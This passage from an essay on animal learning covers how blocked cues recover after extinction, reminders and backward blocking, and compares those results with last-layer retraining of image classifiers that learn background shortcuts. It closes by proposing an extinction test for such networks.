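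In the earlier calculation, the blocked rats had a strength of 0.995 for the noise and 0.005 for the light. Suppose the learning rate is 0.25 for the noise and −0.10 for the absent light. On the first extinction trial the error is −0.995, so the noise loses 0.25 and the light gains 0.10. After ten trials the noise is down to 0.06 and the light is up to 0.38. Further extinction adds little because the light gains strength only while the noise is losing it, and the light levels off at about 0.40.

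This makes the 800 presentations hard for the revised rule to explain as well. The rule predicts that most of the recovery will come early, while the rat is still losing its fear of the noise. Yet two-phase blocking did not change after 200 presentations, and the work by Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller suggested that extinction had to continue well after the rats had stopped showing fear of the blocking cue. A slower learning rate would spread the recovery over more trials, but it should also make the fear of the noise last longer.

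Anthony Dickinson and Jane Burke proposed a different mechanism in 1996, based on an older theory by Wagner. In Wagner's theory, each event has many elements in memory, which can be inactive, partly active or fully active. The event itself makes its elements fully active, whereas a cue that calls the event to mind makes them only partly active. A cue and an outcome become linked when both are fully active. Blocking occurs because the noise has already made many of the shock's elements partly active, leaving fewer that the shock can make fully active alongside the light. Dickinson and Burke added that two events also become linked when both are partly active. On each extinction trial, the noise alone makes both the light and the shock partly active, which strengthens the link between them.

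Both revisions can therefore explain recovery after extinction without a hidden association. They explain recovery after a delay less easily, because they rely on trials with the blocking cue to strengthen the target cue.

### Failures to find recovery

Rauhut, McPhee and colleagues (2000), in *Conditioned inhibition training of the competing cue after compound conditioning*, tested conditions in which the comparator hypothesis and both revised learning theories predicted recovery, but found none. They used a stronger treatment this time because, in an earlier attempt, the rats' fear of the blocking cue had kept returning between extinction sessions.

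The blocking cue was a two-minute pause in a background noise and the target cue was a light. The rats had six trials in which the pause ended with a shock, then 12 with the pause and light together. Over the next 24 days, one group learned that a shock followed a tone on its own but not the tone and pause together. These rats also had trials with the pause alone, and in total they experienced the pause without a shock 79 times, or for 158 minutes. By the end, the pause no longer frightened them and suppressed their fear of the tone.

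Blocked rats given unshocked pauses were still no more afraid of the light than blocked rats whose fear of the pause was intact. A second experiment raised the number of unshocked pauses to 102 and gave the same result. In that experiment, rats that had learned about the light alone remained quite frightened when tested with the light and pause together, so the change from compound to single cue could not by itself explain why the blocked rats feared the light so little.

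The treatment should have worked particularly well under the Van Hamme–Wasserman rule. A tone with a strength of 1 nearly doubles the negative error when it accompanies the pause, so the absent light should gain about 0.20 on the first such trial instead of 0.10. Both revised theories require the pause to remind the animals of the light, and Rauhut and colleagues concede that presenting the pause so often without the light may have stopped it from doing so. But that should have happened gradually, after the early trials had produced most of the gain.

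Defenders of the comparator hypothesis can reply that Rauhut and colleagues still used too little extinction. Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller had suggested that recovery might need about 50 unshocked presentations of the blocking cue for every shocked one. Rauhut and colleagues gave 79 after 18 shocked trials, or about four to one. They answer that total exposure time matters more than the number of presentations, and that theirs was longer than the longest used by Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller. They also cite a 1981 experiment that reversed overshadowing with a ratio of only two to one.

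Rauhut and colleagues' most persuasive evidence comes from later tests of the blocking cue, the pause. The rats showed no fear of the pause just before or just after the light test. In the second experiment, the pause was later paired with shock again. Fear of the pause should have returned suddenly if a hidden link had survived, but it did not. These results suggest that the rats had learned little fear of the light, rather than that something was still suppressing it.

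After Rauhut and colleagues excluded rats that had not learned the tone discrimination, the main comparisons were between groups of six and eight rats and between groups of five and eight. A modest recovery could easily go undetected in groups this small. The controls had learned about the light alone, so the low fear in the other rats combined blocking with overshadowing. This confound matters less for the comparator hypothesis, which predicts recovery from both.

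More than one laboratory has reported these failures. Rauhut and colleagues list several others, along with experiments in which extinguishing one cue made animals respond less to its companion. Dopson, Pearce and Haselgrove (2009) report another in *Failure of retrospective revaluation to influence blocking*. But Miller co-authored the main extinction, reminder and delay experiments that did find recovery from blocking. That doesn't make the results wrong, but independent replications would be stronger evidence than further positive results from the same group. Recovery also seems fragile in people, since *The hide-and-seek of retrospective revaluation* (2011) reports that it depends on the context.

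### Training the blocking cue afterwards

Backward blocking reverses the usual order of training, so the animal learns first about the compound and then about the blocking cue alone. Researchers then test whether the later training has weakened the animal's response to the target cue. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts no change.

The comparator hypothesis predicts backward blocking because the extra training strengthens the indirect route. The Van Hamme–Wasserman rule also predicts it. If the noise and light each have an associative strength of 0.5 after the compound trials, further pairings of noise and shock raise the noise to 1 and, at the rates used above, lower the light to 0.3.

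Kawai, Nishida and Imada, in *Effects of Postconditioning Manipulations Following Compound Conditioning on Conditioned Licking Suppression*, found the opposite in thirsty rats. Training one cue before the compound reduced fear of the other, as in ordinary blocking, but training it afterwards increased that fear. A simple explanation is that the target cue reminded the rats of the blocking cue, which now predicted shock more strongly. This indirect link between the target and shock would then add to fear instead of competing with it. It would also explain why extinguishing one cue sometimes weakens the response to the other.

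Pineño and colleagues obtained backward blocking in rats, using a procedure called sensory preconditioning. The animal first learns that cues predict a neutral event, and only later that the neutral event predicts something important, such as a shock. Perhaps a link between two harmless events is easier to revise than a fear the rat has already acquired. People show backward blocking more readily, and they may do so by reasoning. Someone who learns that two foods together cause an allergic reaction, and later that one of them does so alone, has less reason to suspect the other.

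Backward blocking may not require a new rule for absent cues. In *Retrospective revaluation as simple associative learning*, Ghirlanda argues that essentially the Rescorla–Wagner mechanism can produce it if the stimuli are represented suitably. If a one-layer network codes an absent cue as −1 instead of 0, gradient descent multiplies the error by −1 and moves that cue's weight in the opposite direction from the weights of cues that are present, much as Van Hamme and Wasserman proposed. In the image networks used for last-layer retraining, the inputs to the last layer typically cannot be negative, so an absent feature leaves its last-layer weight almost unchanged.

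### Why last-layer retraining is a different test

The treatments that revive a blocked cue in animals and the one that revives a neglected feature in networks differ in what the learner sees between training and test:

| Treatment | Experience before the test | New pairings of target and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Blocking cue without the outcome | None |
| Reminder | Outcome, target cue or apparatus, separately | None |
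| Delay | No further trials | None |
| Last-layer retraining | Core feature with correct labels | Often hundreds |

Retraining the last layer is therefore closer to relearning than to recovery, because it could succeed even if the old layer had given the bird features a weight of zero. It shows which features the hidden layers make available, whereas the animal experiments test whether the animal had already learned the link between the blocked cue and the outcome.

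A closer network test would weaken the shortcut without showing the core feature. With the bird pictures, it could go like this:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on birds with matching backgrounds. Record its logits for waterbirds and landbirds on plain grey.
2. Freeze the hidden layers. Train the existing last layer on landscapes without birds, with a target probability of 0.5 for every picture, until water and land no longer affect the answer.
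3. Show the birds on grey again, without any further training, and compare the logits with the earlier ones.

A two-class network has no label for "nothing happened", so the target of 0.5 stands in for the missing shock. Labelling water as "landbird" would reverse the shortcut instead of extinguishing it.

The last step has to be a test of the target cue alone. In the earlier two-weight network with cross-entropy loss, the shortcut had a weight of 7.46 and the core feature 0.55 after a long second phase. Extinguishing the shortcut brings its weight to zero and leaves the core feature's weight at 0.55. When the two cues conflict, the network goes from following the shortcut with 99.9% confidence to following the core feature with 63% confidence. This change occurs only because the shortcut no longer interferes. The core feature has not recovered, since the network's confidence on it alone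 is 63% both before and after extinction. The animal results are surprising because the rats' response changed even though the blocking cue was absent from the test.

In step 3, a grey background may itself push the logits slightly towards one class, and extinction could remove that push. The gap between the average logits for waterbirds and landbirds is a better measure, because a push that affects both kinds of bird equally cancels out. It would also help to train a network on two separate tasks, each with its own shortcut, and extinguish only one of the shortcuts. Only the feature that accompanied the extinguished shortcut should recover, as in the last experiment by Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller.

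An ordinary classifier would probably not show recovery, because it never compares a feature's contribution with that of an absent feature it was paired with in training. If some hidden units respond to both birds and backgrounds, extinction might even weaken the response to birds, which would be closer to the result of Kawai and colleagues than to recovery.

The retraining experiments by Kirichenko, Izmailov and their colleagues did not include this test, and it is unclear whether anyone has published it. The network trained on 7s and 9s below a perfectly reliable top digit would be a good place to start, because its hidden layers had learned something about the lower digits that the test might reveal.
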